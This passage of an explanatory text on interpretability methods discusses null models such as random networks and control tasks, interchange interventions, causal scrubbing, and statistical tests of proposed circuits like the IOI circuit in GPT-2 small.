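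The control also affected a comparison between layers. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, and that this could explain its small lead in accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe itself can learn a control task, but the probe relies on the activations to recognise "walk" before it can give the word its random label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption with a probe that works by prompting the language model. This probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective in the study, although another experiment in the study pointed to the opposite conclusion. Low selectivity can therefore mean either that the probe is good at memorising or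 that the activations make words easy to identify. Researchers can rule out the second explanation when they compare different probes on the same activations, but not when they compare layers.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-weights test to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

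- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) left in place
- the model as it was before its first step of training
- a control with trained weights, in which every token's input vector was fresh random noise, so that a word never had the same vector twice.

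To score an item in an autoencoder's dictionary, a language model read passages that activate the item and wrote a description of it. The language model then used the description to judge whether tokens marked in other passages activate the item. Guessing would score 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. Random versions of the smallest models got relatively low scores. Two earlier studies had also found clear differences between trained and random networks, one using a single-layer transformer and the other transformers trained on chess. The failure therefore occurs only in some models, but these include the larger language models, which are closer to the ones people most want to explain.

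One item from a random network shows how this can happen. It responded to the token "Christian", both in "Hans Christian Anderson" and in a sentence about Christian leaders. Its description covered proper nouns and nouns with associations "often related to religion or technology". The item detected the token, not anything about religion. Detecting a token is easy to describe and requires no learned computation beyond keeping different tokens apart.

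Heap and colleagues checked whether such items were typical by measuring how widely each item's activation was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $t$, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

which is zero for an item that responds to only one token. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random ones it stayed lower. Only the trained models had items that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. So the autoencoders had found something in the trained models that was missing from the random ones, and the average description score had concealed it.

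Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average score does not show that an autoencoder has found learned features, but they do not claim that autoencoders fail to find them. The paper's original title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, sounded more like a criticism of the autoencoders.

A follow-up kept the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, with the dictionary's directions either frozen at random values or allowed to move only slightly from them. They report that these restricted autoencoders match ordinary ones. Autoencoders with slightly movable directions had a description score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and scored 0.73 on a test of editing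 facts, compared with 0.72.

The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because directions that could move "a little" still had a lot of room to learn. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so training could still give a direction of length 1 a component of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ along any direction perpendicular to that starting point. That is large for Gemma's activations, which have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. The null model may well contain learned structure, which it is supposed to lack. When the directions could not move at all, one type of autoencoder accounted for 58% of the variance in the activations, against 85% for the ordinary version, and editing scores for another type were also clearly lower. The fully frozen version did about as well as the ordinary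 one when the measure was how well the best single item predicts a concept such as sentiment. But with over 70,000 items to choose from, some will correlate with any concept by chance, as in the example of the 600 correlations.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones an autoencoder recovered. In the more realistic of two settings, three of four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. These results are better evidence that an autoencoder can reproduce activations well with the wrong dictionary than the movable directions are. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on autoencoders themselves.

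### Choosing a null that is strong enough

Nulls differ in what they remove, so they test different things. The salmon paper recommends several of the nulls below and says researchers should report which one they chose.

| Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Does the result depend on anything the network learned? |
| Random weights in some layers only | Do these layers add anything to what they receive? |
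| Shuffled labels for the probe | Could the probe score this well by luck? |
| A network trained on shuffled labels | Does the explanation depend on how inputs relate to the correct answers? |
| A random rotation of the activations | Is there something special about individual neurons, or would any set of axes do? |
| An early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) | Was the result already there before the network acquired the ability? |
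| Random directions, matched in size to the claimed one | Would any equally large change to the activations have the same effect? |

Researchers can also scramble the identity of a single variable, which suits claims about one step in an algorithm.

A null can be irrelevant to a claim. Rotating a layer's activations preserves all the distances and angles between them, so a linear probe can do equally well by rotating its weights to match. The rotation therefore doesn't test whether a probe can read sentiment from the layer, but it does test whether neuron 512 detects sentiment, because the sentiment information remains but no longer lines up with that neuron.

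A more common danger is a null that is too weak because it lacks both the claimed mechanism and something else that could produce the same result. The real network then beats the null even if the claim is false.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with the ordinary, trained BERT. The researchers trained a probe on each layer to predict the sentiment of 1,000 sentences, and every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin. Guessing is a weak null because it takes away the words as well as the training. When the researchers compared BERT with 100 randomly initialised copies, which receive the same words, none of its layers was significantly better. The wide margin over guessing was therefore not evidence of learning. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its lead over the random copies tended to grow in later layers, and averaging the activations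 over a whole sentence may hide a good deal.

Heap and colleagues' control with noisy inputs would have been too weak for the same reason. It gave tokens no consistent vectors, so not even a detector for "Christian" could exist. If it had been their only null, the autoencoders would have passed the test easily. Smaller choices, such as how to randomize the weights, also matter. On several measures, networks whose random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights resembled the trained models more than the original untrained networks did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights.

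### What a seven-point difference supports

Suppose a probe for sentiment scores 78% on a trained network and 71% on a random network with the same architecture, and guessing would score 50%. The probe beats chance by 28 points on the trained network, but 21 of those points appear without any training, so they are no evidence that the network learned anything about sentiment. Only the remaining seven points could support a claim about learning.

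One random network is not enough to show that the seven points are real, since another set of random weights might have given 75% or 79%. The salmon paper therefore recommends repeating the whole procedure on many random networks. If $T$ is the score on the trained network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the scores on $B$ random ones, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T_b \geq T}{B + 1}$$

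If none of 100 random networks reaches 78%, then $\hat{p} = 1/101 \approx 0.01$. If 12 of them do, $\hat{p} = 13/101 \approx 0.13$, and the difference could easily be luck. Twenty random networks are enough to get below 0.05 if none reaches 78%, since $1/21 \approx 0.048$. These networks don't need training, so most of the extra work is refitting the probe.

A significant difference would support the claim that training made sentiment easier to decode with this kind of probe. It would not show that the network uses sentiment for anything. It also would not measure how much of the trained network's information about sentiment is learned, because training may have substituted something better for some of what a random network passes along.

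### Random networks can carry real information

There is a good objection to calling all these results false positives. Unlike a dead fish, a random network preserves much of the structure of the real sentences it receives. Heap and colleagues themselves say that an autoencoder trained on a random network may be interpreting it correctly.

They give a simple mathematical reason. Suppose an input vector $x$ is a sum of a few features, so that $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. If a layer multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$, the result is

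$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the same few features are active, so an autoencoder that recovers them has found something real. Neural network layers also include nonlinear steps, but in Heap and colleagues' small experiments, random networks with such steps seemed to preserve this structure too, or even strengthen it.

This objection is right that if a probe can read sentiment from a random BERT's activations, with enough data to rule out luck, then those activations contain information about sentiment. But the null model refutes the inference that if a probe can read something from a network's activations, the network must have learned to compute it.

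The distinction matters in the salmon paper's experiment on geography, which trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produce in Pythia-160m. For the null, the experiment kept the trained embeddings and randomised the layers above them. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and probes after the random layers still explained about 38%. So some of the information about location, such as Paris being near Brussels, was already in the embeddings, and finding it in a later layer is not evidence that the layers in between computed it. The trained layers did do better than the random ones, and by the end of the network their lead was about 25 times the random networks' standard deviation. That makes luck a very unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the layers contribute much, because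 even a modest improvement can give a large multiple if the random networks all score about the same.

Researchers can also choose inputs whose correct label cannot be determined just from which words are present. "The film was good, not bad" and "The film was bad, not good" contain the same words but express opposite opinions, so a probe that only detects which words are present cannot tell them apart. A random network might still pass on some information about word order, so researchers would need to compare the trained network with a random one here too. If the trained network clearly did better, it would have done more than pass on the words in its input.

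## How does an intervention put a mechanism at risk?

A probe can clearly outperform its random-network controls even if the network doesn't use the information the probe decodes. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change an activation and measure the effect on the output. This intervention puts a proposed mechanism at risk if the mechanism implies a particular result that would be unlikely under other mechanisms.

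Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. A researcher proposes that the network first computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$, and that $h$, a vector of activations in a middle layer, holds $S$.

### From damage to a predicted answer

The researcher could begin by ablating $h$, which here means setting it to zero. If the network still adds correctly, that is evidence against the claim. If its answers get worse, the result fits the claim, but it also fits $h$ holding $b + c$ or a constant that later layers need.

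A control ablation makes the prediction riskier. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives an example from Nanda and Lieberum, who studied a network that does modular addition (addition that wraps round, like the hours on a clock). They claimed that the network uses certain key frequencies. Zeroing these greatly increased its *loss*, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, while zeroing other frequencies at random had no effect, a difference that general damage to the network would not explain.

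Activation patching replaces $h$ with its value from another input instead of with zero. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), which adds up to 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 9), which adds up to 18. The researcher runs the network on the source, saves $h$, and puts the saved value in place of $h$ during a run on the base. A change in the answer would fit the claim about $S$, but it would also fit many other claims.

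An interchange intervention makes the same swap, but with a definite prediction:

1. Write down the algorithm. Here it is $S = a + b$, then output $S + c$.
2. Map its variables to parts of the network. Here $S$ corresponds to $h$.
3. Work out what the algorithm would output on the base input if $S$ had its value from the source input. That is $(4 + 5) + 3 = 12$.
4. Run the network on the base with $h$ taken from the source, and let the later layers finish the calculation.
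5. Compare the network's answer with 12.

| Network's answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 12 | $h$ carries $a + b$, as the researcher proposed |
| 6 | The later layers do not use $h$, or something else made up for the change |
| 18 | $h$ carries the whole answer |
| 15 | $h$ carries $b + c$, since $(5 + 9) + 1 = 15$ |

One pair of inputs is not enough, because rival claims can imply the same output. If the source had been (4, 5, 6), for example, the claim about $b + c$ would also have implied 12. Even if the outputs match the claim about $a + b$ on many pairs, $h$ might hold $a$ and $b$ separately, with later layers adding them. To check, the researcher could compare $h$ on (4, 5, 9) and (2, 7, 9), where $a + b$ is the same. If $h$ holds only the sum, it should hardly differ between the two inputs.

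An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if interventions on its variables and on the corresponding activations have equivalent effects. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, develop the general theory, which covers algorithms that simplify a network without misdescribing its causal structure. A perfect match is rare in practice, so researchers usually report *interchange intervention accuracy*:

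$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's}}{\text{number of swaps tested}}$$

This score can be misleadingly high when a task has few possible answers. If the algorithm implies that 80% of the swaps will leave a yes-or-no answer unchanged, a part of the network that does nothing will score 80%. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) tests whether networks that judge if one sentence follows from another carry out a proposed logical algorithm. It avoids inflated scores by basing its success rates only on swaps that changed the output.

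### Finding where a variable is

So far the researcher has had to guess that $h$ holds $S$. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* concedes that researchers who test the wrong mappings may miss a real causal structure.

*Distributed alignment search* looks for the mapping automatically, including cases where a variable is spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes the swap as a rotation of the activations into new axes, an exchange of the values along some of those axes, and a rotation back. If $R$ is the rotation and $P$ keeps only the chosen axes, the new activation is

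$$h' = R^{\top}\big[(I - P)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

The search adjusts $R$ until the network's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. In one case it reached 100% accuracy.

Stanford NLP Group's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* applied a version of this search to Alpaca, a language model. The task was to judge whether an amount lies between two limits. The researchers wrote down four algorithms that each solve the task perfectly. One checks each limit separately, for example, and another measures how far the amount is from the midpoint. Since the algorithms give the same answers, only interventions on their intermediate steps can distinguish them. The researchers searched for each algorithm's variables in several layers and positions, then measured accuracy on examples not used in the search.

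Testing on held-out examples guards against a rotation that fits only the training pairs, but not against a mapping so flexible that it makes the wrong algorithm work on new pairs too.

### Swapping everything that should not matter

Interchange interventions test whether an output changes as the hypothesis predicts. *Causal scrubbing*, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests whether behaviour stays the same under every change that the hypothesis implies won't affect it.

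The hypothesis has three parts: a graph of the network's calculation, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a mapping from the nodes of the simple graph to those of the network. In Redwood Research's example, the input includes three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A of the network checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, part D checks whether at least one of these is true, and part C and the third number are irrelevant.

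This permits two kinds of replacement. On the input (5, 6, 7), the researcher can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. The researcher can also replace C's activation with one from any input.

The algorithm makes as many such replacements as the hypothesis permits, all in the same run:

1. Pick a reference input at random. Its correct answer will be used to score the run.
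2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each part that matters, pick a random input on which its variable has the required value.
3. For the parts that do not matter, use activations from a random input.
4. Repeat this for whatever feeds into each part that matters, until the beginning of the network.
5. Calculate the output and its loss, and average the loss over many runs.

For the reference input (5, 6, 7), D should be true. The algorithm might pick (2, 9, 1), which also makes D true but makes A false. It then takes an activation for A from an input whose first number is at most 3, such as (1, 7, 7), and one for B from an input whose second number is greater than 3, such as (0, 8, 3). None of these activations comes from the reference input, yet the network should still give the right answer if the hypothesis is correct.

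The usual score compares the loss after scrubbing with the ordinary loss and with a baseline in which the outputs are shuffled at random among the inputs:

$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Suppose these losses are 1.10 for the random baseline, 0.90 after scrubbing and 0.10 for the intact network. The score is $(1.10 - 0.90)/(1.10 - 0.10) = 0.20$, so the hypothesis leaves most of the network's behaviour unexplained. Researchers usually give the score as a percentage, but it can be negative or exceed 100%.

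### Two explanations under test

Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers thought, based on earlier work, that two heads check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones, while a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. They also had more detailed claims about how the heads get the information for these checks.

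| Claims tested | Score |
|---|---|
| The three heads pass the results of these checks to the output | 93% |
| The same, with details of how the first two heads work | 88% |
| The same, with details of how the third head works | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 72% |

The score falls as the claims become more specific, because specific claims permit more replacements. An earlier version of the first claim left out the check on the opening parenthesis and scored 88%. The researchers remarked that they could not have known from this number alone that anything was missing. They noticed the improvement only because they had a better hypothesis to compare with the earlier one.

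The second test was of *induction heads*, attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. If a text mentions "Dursley" and later has "Durs", such a head helps predict "ley". In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it, so "ley" carries the information that it followed "urs". When "urs" appears again, the induction head in the second layer attends to the token with that mark, "ley", and copies it.

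The test used a model with two layers of eight heads each, on web text selected so that induction was likely to help. When the researchers replaced the inputs to the two induction heads with activations from unrelated text, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. They used this gap of 0.053 as the behaviour to explain, so a score of 35% means the loss was still about 0.194.

An attention head has three inputs. The match between the current token's *query* and an earlier token's *key* determines how much the head attends to that earlier token, and the *value* determines what the head copies from it. The companion post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* gives scores for scrubbing each input separately and all three together.

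| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also include the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leave four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead of leaving them intact, treat three of them as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

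The first row refutes the standard account as a complete explanation of these heads, but not the claim that they perform induction or that the two steps are part of how they do it. When the researchers described the experiment to some of the people who had proposed the account, they guessed the score roughly right.

The researchers preferred the last hypothesis to the one before it, even though it scored lower. The earlier hypothesis left four heads intact, which made the test easier to pass because the hypothesis then ruled out nothing about what those heads do. The last hypothesis claims that three of those heads mostly attend to copies of the current token, wherever they occur, which has the same effect as attending to the current token itself.

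All five rows use the same pairs of texts, and the researchers used the scores to guide their revisions. The final 86% therefore shows how well they managed to fit this model. A test on another model of the same design would be more independent.

### Is the theory wrong, or the experiment?

A prediction can fail because an auxiliary assumption about the intervention is false, or succeed because the results happen to add up to the predicted value.

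**Unusual activations.** Setting a part to zero or to its average, or adding random noise to it, can give later layers activations that no ordinary input produces. Noise may also have no effect if the normal activations are much larger than the noise. Redwood Research prefers to replace the part's activation with its activation on another input, because the claim being tested is usually that the part carries no relevant information, not that the network could do without it.

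Patching can combine activations from real inputs in a way that no real input would produce. Testing the full hypothesis about parentheses could mix activations from as many as 51 inputs in one run. To check whether this matters, researchers can compare the activations downstream of a patch with those on ordinary inputs, then repeat the test using only swaps that keep the downstream activations in the ordinary range. If the failures disappear, the patch probably caused them, but if they persist, they are stronger evidence against the mechanism.

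This problem also limits which tests scrubbing can include. When a reader suggested adding interventions that should change the behaviour, one of the researchers, replying for Redwood Research, said such interventions might push the model so far from its normal state that a correct explanation would fail. Interchange interventions carry that risk but allow a more specific prediction.

Other parts of a model can compensate for an ablation and hide its effect, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. Suppose that name mover heads add 3 points to the score for "Mary". When researchers ablate them, backup heads contribute an extra 2.5 points, so the score drops by only 0.5. Researchers can separate the two effects by holding the backup heads at their original activations while ablating the name movers. If the score now drops by 3, the name movers contributed as claimed, and the assumption that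 nothing would replace them was false. If it still drops by 0.5, the claim about the name movers is probably false.

The type of ablation also matters here. A backup component might activate only when the main component's output is zero. Zeroing the main component would then make it look useless, because the backup would compensate. Replacing the main component's activation with one from another input would keep the backup off and reveal the damage.

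A false hypothesis can score 100% if scrubbing makes some predictions better and others worse, so that the effects cancel out. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* demonstrates this with a program that should add up a list of numbers but always answers 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last number in the list, which is always 1 or −1.

Scrubbing replaces the last number at random. Half the time it stays the same, and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time 1 becomes −1, which lowers the answer by 2 and happens to make it correct. In the remaining quarter −1 becomes 1, and the error grows to 4. The average error is

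$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 4 = 2$$

which is exactly what it was before. Random answers have an average error of 6, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score.

The mistake shows up in the loss on each input. The average error falls from 2 to 1 on lists that end in 1 but rises from 2 to 3 on lists that end in −1. The risk of this mistake is greatest when the network under study performs badly, because there is more room for accidental improvement.

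The score for a scrubbed network depends on the baseline. The parentheses network's 72% was calculated from a loss of 1.22 after scrubbing and a baseline loss of 4.30 for shuffled answers. In the dataset, 26% of the strings were balanced. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% probability of balance would have a loss of about 0.57, less than half the scrubbed network's. With this program as the baseline, the score would be about −113%.

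The scrubbed network classified 82% of the strings correctly, compared with 74% for a program that always answers "unbalanced". Accuracy can give a different impression from loss because loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, so a few of them can outweigh many correct answers. Researchers should therefore choose the measure and baseline before the test and include a simple guesser for comparison. They can also compare the scrubbed network's output with the original output on each input. If the outputs agree but the score is bad, the problem is the measure, whereas if they often disagree, the hypothesis leaves out something about what the network does.

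### What a passing score leaves open

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* also contains evidence that the method works when the truth is known. It tested 24 hypotheses about the order in which a program adds four digits. Correct hypotheses had a loss of about zero, compared with 68.2 for random answers, and the loss grew with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong.

However, the method cannot test how a part works internally if the hypothesis describes that part as a single step. If researchers claim only that some part sorts a list, the score will be the same whichever sorting procedure the part uses. To make a particular procedure refutable, they would have to propose its steps and map them to smaller parts. Two procedures that agree on all the test data may also behave differently on new data.

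Redwood Research concedes several further limits:

- Scrubbing swaps activations only between inputs with exactly the same value of a variable. This is a poor fit for continuous quantities, where an approximate match would be more sensible.
- It needs inputs that match. If a hypothesis concerns a text with a certain first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a certain last name after each, there may be only one such text.
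- It cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and may barely penalise a mistake between features that usually do.
- It can overrate a hypothesis that ignores a harmful part. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the right name's score, and a hypothesis that scrubs out their relation to the input may make the remaining heads look better than they are.

The researchers suggested catching some of these false passes by having an opponent add details to the hypothesis, looking for any that greatly changed the score. This could expose a hypothesis whose score depended on leaving something out. The researchers had not worked out how to do this when the opponent's description of the network is incompatible with the original one. Even without an opponent, the time scrubbing takes can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

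One reader also worried that causal scrubbing sets the bar too high for a circuit. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* replied that the hypothesis implies the swaps are harmless, so it is hard to see how it could be true if they do harm. The commenter also described scrubbing as a way to calculate one prediction of a hypothesis. A false hypothesis can make a true prediction, so passing is weaker evidence for a hypothesis than failing is against it.

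The developers later became less sure about what the scores mean. One of them said he had made a substantial mistake in thinking he understood them, and proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs that fool the network. According to another comment, Buck Shlegeris still considered the score the most reasonable one available, but he said the work's main contribution was its negative results. He wrote in a review under Redwood Research's post that these results led the organisation to abandon interpretability research a few months later. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy examples.

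### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Both interchange interventions and scrubbing judge a hypothesis mainly by the network's final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, argue that researchers should also check directly whether the intermediate steps match. They require a translation $\alpha$ that reads the algorithm's variables from the network's activations, much as a probe does, and a translation $\gamma$ that turns values of those variables back into activations.

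They then set out four conditions, or axioms, each of which must hold on at least a share $1 - \epsilon$ of inputs.

| | For each step separately | For all steps up to that point |
|---|---|---|
| Do the values match? | Given the values read from the network just before a step, the algorithm produces the values read just after it | Starting from the input, the algorithm produces the values read from the network |
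| Does the output stay the same? | Replacing one step of the network with the algorithm's step leaves the answer unchanged | Replacing all the steps so far leaves the answer unchanged |

For the network that adds three numbers, the conditions in the right-hand column come to

$$\Pr[\alpha(h) = a + b] \geq 1 - \epsilon$$

$$\Pr[\text{answer with } h \text{ replaced by } \gamma(a + b) = \text{usual answer}] \geq 1 - \epsilon$$

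The conditions in the right-hand column are necessary because small errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, and no two steps are wrong on the same input, the whole algorithm could be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the evidence given for a well-known explanation of a modular addition network resembled the two conditions in the left-hand column, but not those in the right.

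The conditions are easy to check. Researchers count how often each one fails on test inputs, which don't need labels, and calculate a confidence interval for the failure rate. If a condition never fails on 1,000 random inputs, the upper end of a 95% interval is about 0.37%.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the conditions to a transformer that they had trained to decide whether any choice of true and false values would satisfy every clause in a formula. Each formula had ten clauses, such as "$x_0$ or not $x_1$", and up to five variables. According to their explanation, the first layers identify the clauses, and the later layers check the possible choices of values, of which there are at most $2^5 = 32$. They report that the explanation meets the conditions. This is a demanding test for an explanation of a whole network, but the task is much simpler than what large language models do.

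They describe the conditions as necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and the adding network shows why. Suppose that $h$ holds $a$ and $b$ separately. A researcher could let $\alpha$ add them, and let $\gamma$ turn a sum such as 9 into the activations for $a = 9$ and $b = 0$. The later layers would then add 9, 0 and $c$ and get the right answer. Both conditions would hold, although the network never computes $a + b$ where the researcher claims it does. To put that claim at risk, the researcher would have to restrict $\alpha$ beforehand so that it could read a sum from the activations but not calculate one.

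## How is a proposed circuit tested statistically?

A claim about a circuit covers a whole class of inputs, but researchers can test it only on a sample. No circuit reproduces a trained network's behaviour exactly, so they also have to decide how much mismatch counts against the claim and test whether a randomly chosen circuit would match just as well.

### The standard example

Researchers have tried many of these tests on the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for *indirect object identification*, or IOI. In this task, the model has to predict the indirect object of a sentence, such as who gets the drink in the example about John and Mary at the store. *Interpretability in the Wild* describes the circuit as 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Four of the groups are the name movers, their backups, the S-inhibition heads and the heads that lower the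 correct name's score. The other three detect the repeated name. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, while previous token heads and induction heads together find the repetition by another route.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations outside it with averages from similar sentences that contain three different names. They then measured the *logit difference*, which is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. It averages 3.56 in the full model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) report in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the circuit's logit difference is 87% of the full model's. This percentage is one measure of *faithfulness*, or how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's behavior.

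The circuit covers only attention. The researchers left the other layers, called MLPs, intact. When they removed all the MLPs after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

A figure of 87% is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore turned three requirements into statistical tests: the circuit should perform like the full model, nothing outside it should do the task, and it should have no unnecessary connections. In each test, the *null hypothesis* is that the circuit meets the requirement. Researchers reject this hypothesis when data like theirs would be unlikely ($p < 0.05$) if it were true, and otherwise the circuit passes.

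### Equivalence

Let $\Delta$ be the circuit's score on an input minus the full model's score. If the two are equally good, each should win about half the time. The null hypothesis is

$$H_0: \left| P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| < \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance that the researchers choose. The statistic is the distance between one half and the share of inputs on which the circuit wins. Rejection means that the circuit and the model do not perform equally well. Winning too often also counts against the circuit, because the claim is that it reproduces the model.

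With no tolerance this is the *sign test*, which treats each input as the toss of a fair coin. Suppose the circuit beats the model on 65 of 100 inputs. The chance of a split at least that uneven is

$$p = 2 \sum_{k=65}^{100} \binom{100}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{100} \approx 0.004$$

so we reject equality. If the circuit wins on 13 of 20 inputs, the share is the same, but

$$p = 2 \sum_{k=13}^{20} \binom{20}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 0.26$$

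and the circuit passes. If a circuit's true share of wins is 65%, a test on 20 inputs will miss the difference about three times in four. A small sample can therefore let a bad circuit pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests make this kind of mistake.

The test has a tolerance of 0.1, so it accepts any true share of wins between 40% and 60%. A result of 65 wins in 100 would pass ($p \approx 0.18$), but 650 in 1,000 would fail.

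One remedy is to take as the null hypothesis that the true share lies outside 40–60%, and to accept the circuit only if the data reject that hypothesis. Fifty wins in 100 would then be enough to accept it ($p \approx 0.03$), but ten in 20 would not ($p \approx 0.24$), although the observed share is 50% in both cases.

The test also doesn't measure how far the circuit's score is from the full model's on each sentence. A circuit that recovered exactly 87% of the logit difference on every sentence would fail because it always scored lower than the model, while one that scored far too high on half the sentences and far too low on the rest would pass.

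### Independence

If a circuit is solely responsible for a task, the rest of the network should be useless for it. The full model's score on a sentence should then not help predict the score that the rest of the network gets on the same sentence. The null hypothesis is that the two scores are statistically independent.

Shi and colleagues use the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* rather than an ordinary correlation, which could miss a relationship that does not follow a straight line. The criterion in effect compares inputs in pairs. It is large when inputs that get similar scores from the model also tend to get similar scores from the remainder, whatever the shape of the relationship. To find out how large it would be by chance, they shuffle the model's scores among the inputs many times and recompute it each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a larger value than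 the real data.

Rejection means that some information relevant to the task remains after the circuit is removed, but the remainder may still be unable to do the task. For example, both scores might rise a little for common names.

### Minimality

To find unnecessary connections, researchers remove one connection $e$ from the circuit $C$ and measure the average size of the change in its score:

$$\delta(e, C) = \text{average of } |\,\text{score of } C - \text{score of } C \text{ without } e\,|$$

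To test whether a connection is necessary, Shi and colleagues compare the change from removing it with the change from removing a connection that does not matter. They add a random path to the circuit, assume that the path is useless, remove one of the connections it added and record the change. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. The null hypothesis is that removing the tested connection has a larger effect than removing a random one in over 90% of cases. The test statistic is the share of random connections whose removal has a smaller effect. If they reject the null hypothesis, they treat the connection as unnecessary. The circuit fails if it has even one such connection after a Bonferroni correction for the number tested.

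This is a strict standard. A connection that mattered more than 850 of 1,000 random ones would still count as unnecessary.

### Which circuits passed

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known. One program reverses a sequence and the other calculates the proportion of x's. Researchers had found the other four in trained models: the IOI circuit, an induction circuit, a greater-than circuit and a docstring circuit. The greater-than task is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The docstring task is to predict which variable a Python function's documentation will describe next.

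| Circuit | Equivalence (share of inputs on which it beats the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass (identical to the model) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (0.000) | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Reported as a pass in the main results and a fail in the appendix |

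None of the discovered circuits is an exact and complete account of its task. The failures of equivalence are clear, since the full model usually outperforms the circuit on far more inputs than the reverse. The induction circuit passed the independence test less securely. Its statistic rounds to 0.001, as do those of the IOI and docstring circuits, which failed, so the different verdict may be partly due to the data. On minimality, the researchers could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and about half of the greater-than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

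These results refute the claim that the IOI circuit does everything the model does on this task, but not the claim that its heads account for much of the model's performance.

### Comparing a circuit with random ones

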